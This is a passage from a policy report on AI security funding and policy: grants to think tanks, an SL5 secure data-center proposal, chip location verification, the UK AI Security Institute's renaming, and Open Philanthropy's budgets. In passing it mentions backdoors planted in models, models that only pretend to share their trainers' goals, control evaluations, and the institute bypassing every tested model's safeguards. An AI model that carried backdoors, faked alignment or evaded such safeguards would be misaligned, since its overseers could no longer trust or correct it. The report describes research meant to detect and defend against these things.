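| IFP | 2023 | $9.3m | 3 years | $3.1m |
| IAPS | January 2024 | $3.0m | Not stated | – |
| IAPS | April 2024 | $0.8m | Not stated | – |
| IAPS | April 2025 | $11.5m | 2 years | $5.8m |

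These grants total about $40 million, more than the $32 million RAND received in its six gifts. The second grant to CNAS provided roughly 60% more per year than the first, and support for IFP doubled. But security was one subject among many at all three institutes. IFP's 2024 tax filing, for example, lists two immigration specialists alongside Fist among its best-paid staff. Probably a few million dollars at most went to AI security in the strict sense.

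The labels also help show whether security displaced alignment research. The money for CNAS and IAPS came from Open Philanthropy's AI risk budget, where security competed with alignment research at least in principle, while the IFP grants came from a program that would not have funded alignment research anyway.

Other donors gave less. EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* lists $480,000 for IFP from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, along with support from Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* records $156,770 for the project that led to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. This is the only case among the three institutes where both the donor and the report identify the grant behind a publication.

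### Nevo's sprint to SL5

In an essay for IFP's 2025 collection *The Launch Sequence*, Nevo starts from the claim that if US national security came to depend on AI systems, the country would need years to protect them from hostile states. Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't solve this themselves. First, they bear only part of the harm. For example, a foreign state could hide a backdoor in a model for use in a future war without reducing the developer's peacetime profits. Second, they compete so closely that a company spending heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

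As evidence, Nevo cites the companies' own safety policies. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security, which would not stop organized criminals or insiders, for a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI's policy did not commit it to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

The proposal is for a program lasting two to three years. The White House's National Security Council and its science office would lead it, and the Pentagon, the Commerce and Energy Departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation would take part. It has five strands:

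- **Software.** The National Security Agency (NSA) would help AI companies audit their code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and to prove mathematically that software behaves as specified.
- **Hardware.** The government would share some of its technology against tampering, fund research on secure chips and map the supply chain. It might also stockpile critical components, as it does oil.
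- **Staff.** The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would develop background checks for AI workers, which may require changes to employment law.
- **Buildings.** Agencies would study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, build small pilots, and then build full-scale sites.
- **Operations.** The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins, and companies would have to fix what they found quickly.

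The pilot sites would run finished models but not train new ones. They would also protect a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. The government would own the full-scale sites, and private partners would help run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars and gives no figure for the other four strands. Twenty billion dollars would be 500 times the total in the table above, so donors can fund advocacy for the program and some early research, but not the program itself.

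Nevo's first reason supports public spending, but the second supports a rule more than a subsidy. Free tools lower the cost of security, but a company that uses them still moves more slowly than a rival that doesn't, unless both are required to use them. Nevo leaves open whether the government should require, reward or permit the use of SL5. Like the SL5 Task Force, Nevo wants preparation to start now and the decision to come later, which postpones the dispute over who must use SL5 and when.

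### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification is the chip proposal that went furthest in Washington. It is far cheaper than the sprint and addresses a different threat. Nevo wants to keep American models from being stolen or sabotaged, while location verification is meant to catch chips smuggled into countries where US law forbids their sale. It bears on the theft of weights only indirectly, because a state with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a stolen model.

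Satellite positioning isn't suitable for verifying the location of AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that an operator can fake the signals, and that they often don't get through the walls of a data center. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found delay-based methods the most promising. In these methods, a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip proves the reply is its own with a secret key stored inside it.

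No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends the chip a message and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later. The message and reply together traveled at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip isn't there. The true distance is less than 1,500 kilometers because signals are slower in fiber-optic cable and the chip needs time to answer.

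A reply after 20 milliseconds proves much less, because it shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometers, a range that includes part of southern China. The chip could be there, or it could be in Singapore on a slow connection. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed one up, so a quick reply is enough to clear a chip, but a slow one is only a reason to inspect it. The method therefore needs landmarks in many places.

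In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A smuggler could then leave a small device holding the key in Singapore to answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. This worked with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but it is too early to tell whether it would work as well across the many thousands of chips in a real data center.

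IAPS also discussed a stronger version, in which regulators could remotely slow down or lock a chip in a forbidden place. This would let regulators enforce the restrictions, not just check for violations, but the remote control would also be a target for hackers.

### What reached policy

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the plan directs agencies to work with industry on chip location verification. It also recommends high-security data centers for military and intelligence use, which should withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This description is close to RAND's definition of SL5.

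IAPS claimed some of the credit in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, which lists six priorities that the plan "incorporates" from the institute's submission to the government and its other research. The claim is strongest for location verification, because the 2024 report came out before officials adopted the idea. Aarne, who co-wrote the report, called it the first full one on the subject. IAPS also wrote that it had "talked a lot about" secure data centers in private and would soon publish a report on them, but outsiders can't check those conversations, and RAND had already published its security levels in May 2024.

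No official appears to have credited IAPS with either idea, so the evidence for its influence is weaker than for RAND's, which acknowledged contributing recommendations to Biden's executive order. The overlap between the plan and the IAPS list could reflect IAPS's influence, or both could have drawn on ideas then circulating in Washington.

Nevo's essay almost certainly had no effect on the plan. It calls the federal AI testing center CAISI, a name the center received only in June 2025, so the essay came out a few weeks before the plan at the earliest. Any influence on the data center passage more likely came from RAND's earlier work or its advice to officials.

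The plan was also only a set of recommendations. Jenny Marron of IAPS pointed out that the three executive orders released with it dealt with promoting AI, not securing it. Aarne noted that the plan called only for "exploration" of location verification, and that the export control bureau would need a larger budget to act on what it learned.

Congress went further on chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, two months before the plan, though the bill's sponsors later cited the plan in support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Huizenga credited the administration's technical assistance and feedback from industry.

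By then the bill was less closely tied to the research. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Location pings are only one option, so the bill could become law without any chip reporting its location. In November 2026 Congress was still considering including the bill in its annual defense legislation. The chip industry's main association had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

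Measures to protect the models themselves have made less progress. IAPS researchers backed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA draw up a strategy for helping AI companies defend themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The government has not announced anything on the scale of Nevo's sprint.

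### Donors or demand

Donors asked for some of this research. Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for work on chip mechanisms that could enforce export controls, secure model weights and verify international agreements. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy paid for a project on chip export controls at the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosted the SL5 Task Force (*IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy*, 2025). The timing also suggests that donors influenced the research. Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to CNAS in July 2022, three months before the US introduced broad controls on AI chips, and the two chip reports of 2024 preceded the bill in Congress.

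AI safety groups then lobbied for policies based on this research. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigned for location verification, arguing that chipmakers could add it through a software update and that prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips.

Yet lawmakers had their own reasons to support chip security legislation. The House committee on China presented the Chip Security Act as a response to its findings about the Chinese company DeepSeek and its use of Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the bill gained urgency in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Donors with no particular tie to AI safety were also interested in the field. In 2024 the Carnegie Corporation renewed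 its support for CNAS research on competition with China in AI and quantum technology, according to the foundation's *Center for a New American Security*.

Most of Open Philanthropy's money also came without instructions to study security. An institute with general support can choose topics its audience cares about, and in Washington that audience cared about China. The Founders Pledge grant shows that a donor's aim and an institute's framing can differ. Founders Pledge wanted the government to prepare for AI systems that escape human control. It chose CNAS partly because CNAS had good access to officials and had former staff in senior national security jobs. The resulting report is subtitled *Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership* and treats loss of control as one national security risk among several. CNAS states that it keeps sole editorial control over its work, and nothing in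 the report suggests otherwise.

Comparing chips with weights helps separate the two explanations. The same funder supported research on both, and RAND's work on weights was at least as thorough as anything on chips. But only the chip proposal got a unanimous committee vote, after a smuggling scandal had given lawmakers a concrete problem to solve. Price probably mattered too, because location checks cost the Treasury little and SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions. Most likely, donors paid for specialists before there was much demand for them, and Washington then chose among the specialists' ideas largely in response to events involving China.

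## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Ministers used "security" to mean protecting the country from what people might do with AI, such as making weapons or committing fraud, and partly from AI systems themselves. They didn't mention protecting models from theft, which is what RAND meant by the word.

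### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes the money as start-up funding to help the country build and adopt safe AI. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, as ministers told the UK Parliament. In November, around the time of the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

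Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing. The taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The £100 million was therefore meant for more than safety work.

The institute had a wide remit at first. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* groups the planned tests under misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. The institute acted on the social part of this remit in early 2024, when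 it announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts.

### What changed in Munich

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also argued that businesses will only use AI they trust, so work on security helps the technology spread.

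The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess AI capabilities useful for both civilian research and weapons development. Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. In the same speech, he mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek and said the government would share test results with allies but couldn't discuss them in public.

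The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech as areas of focus, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, but it kept loss of control. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic".

Kyle maintained that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had concentrated on security from the start. The 2023 documents support these claims on misuse and loss of control but contradict them on bias, which the government had named as one of the harms to explore. It is less clear how much research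 on bias the institute ever did, so the renaming may have narrowed its remit more than its work.

### Money, staff and subjects

| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | £100m for the whole taskforce (2023) | £240m for 2026–2030, plus £120m announced in October 2026 |
| Technical staff | 23 researchers in early 2024 | More than 100 by 2026 |
| Bias | In the remit | Outside the remit |
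| Criminal misuse | Part of misuse in general | A dedicated team |
| Loss of control | In the remit | In the remit |
| Main grant program | £8.5m for "systemic safety" | More than £27m for alignment, much of it from partners |

The institute has received more money since it was renamed. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that it received £240 million in the government's June 2025 spending plans. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) counts this toward a research budget for the four financial years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports a further £120 million. If this covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million. These figures can't be fairly compared with the £100 million of 2023, because that sum also covered work that never moved to the institute.

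In October 2026, the Treasury also announced £295 million for other security programs: £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a center that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for cyber defenses. Britain's spending on security in the ordinary sense is therefore growing largely outside the institute. None of this money counts as AI security spending under RAND's definition, because it is mainly meant to protect the public and the country's infrastructure, not AI models.

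The growth in staff started before the renaming. In early 2024, the institute planned to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. By 2026, it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT. The growth continued after the renaming, but these figures give no evidence that the new name caused it.

The institute doesn't appear to have published a count of its teams or papers by subject, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its work concerns cyber misuse, safeguards, protection of models or alignment. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, gives some indication. It lists cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts, which was one of the four headings in 2023.

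In practice, however, the AI Security Institute still did research that would have fitted easily under societal impacts, such as a large study of how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*. The study was one of three items featured on the institute's home page in autumn 2026. Another reported the institute's finding that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The third item announced a closer partnership with Google DeepMind.

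The institute was also researching safeguards before it changed its name. According to Kyle, by February 2025 it had bypassed the safeguards of every model it had tested. Its clearest contribution to the problem of stolen weights is O'Brien and colleagues' data filtering, which limits what a thief could do with a model but doesn't make the model harder to steal.

The institute's legal powers stayed the same. In early 2025, the government still intended to establish it in law as a statutory body, according to the UK Parliament's *FST letter on AI governance*. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still couldn't compel companies to share their models. It depends on companies' goodwill for access before release, which probably limits it more than either of its names has. Cavanaugh and Camilleri considered that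 access under threat.

The institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, transferred it to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce* reports that its former parent department, DSIT, no longer exists.

### The Alignment Project

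On July 30, 2025, less than six months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. It started with £15 million (about $20 million), according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Leads the Way with £15m AI Alignment Project* lists partners including two Canadian research bodies, the British agencies UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, the AI company Anthropic, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences.

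The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, offers researchers up to £1 million, and occasionally more. It was open to proposals from fields beyond computer science, including cognitive science and information theory. The support also includes £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon and venture capital for start-ups working on alignment, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

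The project's advisory board includes two Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Another member, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced its first 60 awards, to projects from eight countries, and another £12 million in funding, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the new money, nearly half, and Microsoft also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. According to the Alignment Project, the whole £27 million was awarded in this first round, which would make the average award about £450,000, less than half the usual maximum.

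The government planned a second round for summer 2026 but doesn't appear to have announced any awards from it yet. If the first round used up the £27 million, the second will need new money.

The £27 million Alignment Project is much bigger than the institute's earlier grant program. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the institute set aside £8.5 million for its Systemic Safety Grants, starting with £4 million for around 20 projects, or about £200,000 each. At the exchange rate Transformer used, the Alignment Project's funding comes to $36 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's six gifts to RAND. The institute therefore became a substantial new source of money for alignment research soon after it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name.

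The fund may be too small. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, questioned whether spending on safety could keep up with the industry's growth. The fund also raises a question about the institute's independence, because OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for it while the institute tests leading companies' models and relies on their cooperation to do so. Nothing published suggests that this has softened the institute's findings, and alignment research is useful whoever pays for it. But the institute could accept the companies' money more comfortably if it had a legal right to test their models.

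### Why a security institute pays for alignment

The simplest explanation is that the government counts loss of control as a security risk, even when no criminal or foreign state is involved. In a February 2025 letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". Tests can reveal such a risk, but alignment research is needed to reduce it.

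Ministers explicitly linked alignment research to security when they launched the fund. In National Technology News' *DSIT launches international coalition for safe AI development*, Kyle says that alignment was at the heart of the institute's work "since day one" and describes that work as safeguarding national security. The official call for applications also warns of consequences for "global safety and security" if alignment research fails to advance.

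The institute also thought others were spending too little on alignment. Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, called alignment one of the "most urgent and under-resourced challenges", DIGIT reported. His new organization received a grant from Coefficient Giving in 2026. A government institute can bring companies, foreign governments and foundations together, which helps explain why its alignment fund grew from £15 million to £27 million in about seven months.

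The interest in alignment continued after Kyle left the job. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was looking closely at alignment and that the government was supporting this "in particular", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. On November 29, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a letter, which the government published the next day. In *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, a Danish newspaper report about the letter, Fischer-Nielsen (2026) describes a breakthrough that has sped up AI development and warns that the people behind it risk losing control. This warning, like the interest in alignment, would have suited the institute's old name just as well.

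### Objections to the narrower remit

Critics objected mainly to the removal of bias from the institute's scope. One, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, welcomed action against criminal misuse but was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias. The critic argued that the government had promised to tackle a wide range of harms through the institute and might now leave many of them unaddressed. They also called for work on AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

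In his letter to the committee, Kyle answered that the government dealt with bias elsewhere. He pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and to the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI responsibly. His reply addresses the charge that the government had abandoned the subject, but the two programs are a less convincing replacement for what the institute had promised in 2023, because he described neither as testing the most advanced models before release. On jobs, the Treasury's October 2026 plan added £10 million a year to study how AI will change work and industry.

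In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research institute, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward the use of advanced AI in defence and national security. It warned that such systems have weaknesses that attackers can exploit, so using them could itself threaten national security. Kyle said the partnership had a narrower purpose, to assess what AI models can do in sensitive fields of science. That is different from putting AI into military systems, but an institute that works closely with the defence ministry may find it harder to criticize the ministry's own use of AI.

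### The American renaming

The US government made a similar change in June 2025. Its AI Safety Institute, created within NIST after Biden's executive order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with the regulation and censorship that he said officials had pursued in the name of national security. The Commerce Department made the center the main contact for companies that volunteer their models for testing. It told the center to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome foreign rules for American technology. The announcement gave no new budget or staffing figures.

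Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names and kept testing models for weapons and hacking risks, but Kyle still spoke of models escaping human control, while Lutnick emphasized innovation. Even so, the Trump administration didn't turn against alignment research. Transformer pointed out that the White House had called for funding similar to the Alignment Project's a week before Britain launched it.

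### Did the word spread?

There is little evidence that the British government's choice of words changed how nonprofits and funders describe themselves. Some did start using "security" more. Berger and Oehlsen wrote about "AI safety and security" in 2025, and the "S" in MATS now stands for "Security". But neither is known to have done so because of the institute, and both had other reasons, such as growing concern about the theft of model weights.

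Several of the institute's partners use the older term "safety" in their names. The Alignment Project's listed backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, an AI Safety Institute in the Australian government, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. British officials also still use the term, and DSIT's 2026 annual report calls the institute the world's leading government body for "AI safety and security research". The institute's current mission statement, in the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, uses neither "safety" nor "security" and refers only to "the risks posed by advanced AI".

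The name is more likely to mislead anyone who sorts grants by recipient, since OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for alignment research.

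## Coefficient Giving's AI budget, 2021–2026

By March 2025, a few weeks after the British institute changed its name, Open Philanthropy was writing about "AI safety and security". It was the largest philanthropic donor to AI safety and had more alignment money to divert to security than any other funder, but its published totals show little sign that it did so. Its giving to technical AI safety, which includes alignment research, was low from 2022 to 2024 for reasons that had little to do with security. In 2025, that giving grew faster than the rest of its AI safety funding.

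### The peak of 2021 and the lean years

Outsiders who added up the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database found that its technical safety giving peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. That was about a fifth of its giving to all causes, which Karnofsky and Berger put at more than $400 million in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. Technical safety giving was lower over the next three years. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety of all kinds in 2023.

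Part of the fall comes from counting multi-year grants entirely in the year they were made. The 2021 total includes all of the five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Spreading it evenly would take $8.8 million off that total and add $2.2 million to each of the next four years. Similarly, in April 2022 Open Philanthropy recorded about $1.84 million to support eleven PhD students for five years. Some researchers therefore still had money in years when the database shows few new grants.

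The funder later put its technical safety giving for 2024 at $46 million, $35.7 million below the peak. Spreading the Berkeley grant over its term closes a little less than a third of that gap. Two or three similar grants could account for the rest, but Open Philanthropy gave other reasons for the decline.

One difficulty was hiring. In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) invited people to help build Open Philanthropy's technical safety program, when its teams on catastrophic risks had more than 20 openings. In March 2024, the chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), listed more aggressive hiring for these teams among the lessons of 2023 in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. Cotra then decided to concentrate on tracking AI progress. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider with technical safety experience, failed to hire one, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro in late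 2024.

A year later, Berger admitted in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that spending on technical safety had been "too slow". He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He also thought the funder had been slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more productive. Researchers could now test on real systems some dangers they had previously only predicted.

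Berger wrote that AI information security, such as work to prevent the theft of model weights, had lacked a "clear internal owner" in recent years, and that the funder had probably been too slow to hire for it as well. It had made a number of security grants by then and planned to do more. This is the funder's own account, but admissions of fault are more believable. If both subjects were short of staff in the same years, security is unlikely to have caused the drop in technical safety funding.

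The grants to RAND are a possible exception. Open Philanthropy committed $29.5 million of its AI risk funding to RAND in 2023 and 2024, but most of that probably went to policy research and training. If it displaced alignment research, the money shifted more toward AI governance than toward security.

### Five totals for 2024

At least five totals exist for the funder's AI safety giving in 2024, and the largest is six times the smallest. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million for technical safety, while a later post by the funder reports $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building combined. Field-building means training people for the field and supporting the organizations that bring them into it.

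| Total for 2024 | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $28m | Outsiders, from the grants database | Technical safety |
| $46m | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | Technical safety |
| About $50m | Berger, March 2025 | Technical safety research projects |
| $63.6m | The *Overview*, January 2025 | AI safety more broadly |
| $168m | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Technical safety, security and field-building |

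The counts differ mostly because they include different things. The *Overview*, for example, counts more than technical research. The 2023 Open Philanthropy grants it cites include $6.9 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and $245,000 for a training program.

Late and missing entries probably explain much of the rest. Open Philanthropy usually took a few months to publish a grant, so an early count misses the most recent ones. Its database also generally left out money it directed for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed for all causes in 2024, and Berger warned that the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the funder's work. The difference between Berger's rough $50 million and the later $46 million is small enough to be rounding or a revision.

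Mixing the counts can produce a false trend. The *Overview*'s $46 million for 2023 covers AI safety in general, while Coefficient Giving's $46 million for 2024 covers only technical work, so comparing them would wrongly suggest a flat budget. In the *Overview*'s own series, the total rose by 38%, from $46 million in 2023 to $63.6 million in 2024. Projections from past amounts are also unreliable. A reader of the *Overview* projected $80 million for 2024, a quarter more than the *Overview* later counted.

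### Did evaluations crowd out other research?

In 2024, critics complained that Open Philanthropy's spending on evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or how it behaves, was crowding out other technical safety research. Berger reported that the funder's technical team spent roughly $25 million, about half of its total for the year, on better benchmarks (standard sets of evaluations) for AI agents. The other half went to everything else, including interpretability and alignment.

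In the funder's defense, Berger wrote that the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these benchmarks to measure whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. He added that work on interpretability and alignment had continued. The use of these benchmarks shows that they had value, but they could still have displaced other useful research.

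Open Philanthropy said it could have spent more on technical safety that year, so money for benchmarks didn't have to come out of alignment research. Staff time was scarcer, however, and a separate request for proposals on benchmarks used some of it. The complaint that benchmarks took resources from alignment research is therefore plausible, even though the funder was underspending.

### The $40 million request for proposals

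Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was the technical team's main attempt to catch up. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Applicants started with a 300-word summary, and the funder aimed to answer within two weeks. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million, and they could pay for anything from a researcher's use of commercial AI models to a new research organization.

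Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in five groups and marked eight of them as favorites.

| Group | Areas | Favorites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | Finding inputs that make an AI agent do what its developers tried to prevent |
| Sophisticated misbehavior | 5 | 2 | Studying models that only pretend to share their trainers' goals |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | Using a model's internal signals to catch harmful actions |
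| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | Estimating the chance of very rare misbehavior |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | New ideas for aligning superintelligent systems |

None of the 21 areas covered protecting model weights, chips or data centers from theft. The funder said it was especially worried about AI systems that develop their own goals. It wanted safety techniques for agents about as capable as people, and techniques that would still work on far more capable systems.

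Several areas borrowed methods from computer security. In the adversarial group, one team tries to make a system behave safely and another tries to break it. One favorite area dealt with backdoors, hidden triggers that a saboteur could plant to change how a model behaves. Researchers were to plant backdoors themselves and see whether alignment techniques could find or remove them. Another favorite, control evaluations, tests the safeguards that AI control researchers design. Chaver's shortlist of security problems includes monitoring AI agents inside a laboratory, so a broad definition of security would cover some of this research.

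Robust unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a model's weights, was the area most relevant to theft because it would leave a thief with a less dangerous model. It was also the only one of the five adversarial areas that the funder didn't mark as a favorite.

Open Philanthropy wrote that the list was biased toward subjects its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to rank the most important research, so the omission of security doesn't prove that the funder thought it unimportant. The omission is unsurprising, since nobody was in charge of security.

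The funder also set a high bar for three areas, including "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence and conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI. Some alignment researchers therefore found it harder to get funding, but they lost out to more experimental safety research rather than to security.

According to Coefficient Giving, the request helped raise technical safety giving to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The funder had concluded that the field was now limited more by money and talent than by a lack of useful lines of research. It also changed its approval process for the request so the team could move faster. The total rose by $111 million, nearly three times the request's planned budget, so either spending through the request far exceeded the plan or much of the increase came from other grants.

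### How "security" joined "safety"

The funder's vocabulary changed before its technical program had much to do with security. In a 2021 request for proposals, Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million over two years for projects on "AI alignment". Its review of 2023 credited its early commitment to "AI safety" with raising awareness of the risks. By the next review, in March 2025, Berger was using "AI safety and security" for the whole field, and the funder put the phrase in the titles of two essays later that year. The phrase seems to have become standard between March 2024 and March 2025, but the program's web page still had its older name, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, in mid-2025.

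Coefficient Giving now also applies the phrase to its past work. In the 2026 letter, it says that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onward and describes the results as work on alignment, control and governance. Berger and Oehlsen use the phrase just as broadly. They list information security as one of four kinds of technical safeguards, alongside training models to behave well, detecting bad behavior and keeping users away from dangerous capabilities. A grant for "AI safety and security" may therefore not involve protecting models from theft at all.

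### From 27% to 45%

Comparing Coefficient Giving's two sets of totals provides a rough test of whether security displaced technical research, assuming that its combined total for technical safety, security and field-building includes all of its technical safety giving.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined total | $168m | $351m | 109% |
| Technical safety | $46m | $157m | 241% |
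| Remainder | $122m | $194m | 59% |
| Technical safety's share | 27% | 45% | |

Technical safety received $111 million of the $183 million increase, and its share of the budget rose from about 27% to 45%. That share should have fallen if security had been pushing technical research aside. The rest of the budget also grew. Using Berger's rougher figure of $50 million for 2024 would put the starting share at 30%, which makes little difference.

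These figures don't show how much went to security, or whether funding shifted toward it, because the remainder combines security with field-building. Suppose that in 2024 security received $10 million and field-building received $112 million. Under the published totals, security could have grown eightfold to $80 million in 2025 while field-building rose to $114 million, or security could have stayed at $10 million while field-building rose to $184 million.

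The categories also overlap. The technical total may contain some security grants, and field-building grants can train both security engineers and alignment researchers. Coefficient Giving's description of the combined total doesn't mention policy research, so the gifts to RAND and the Washington institutes may not be in it. Technical safety funding also covers work other than alignment. About half of it went to benchmarks in 2024, and Coefficient Giving hasn't published a similar breakdown for 2025.

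The totals rule out a cut in technical safety funding in 2025, but that funding might have grown even faster if the funder had ignored security. Coefficient Giving writes in its 2026 letter that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Those are choices between causes, such as AI and global health, and the funder mentions no such conflict there between alignment and security.

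### Two grants on the border

The security total depends on how security is defined. For example, Good Ventures lists $10,943,400 over two years for the OpenMined Foundation to use its PySyft software and secure enclaves for evaluating the most advanced AI models. The grant is for evaluation, but it uses a security technology. Secure enclaves are the sealed areas of a chip used in confidential computing, which RAND recommends for protecting model weights.

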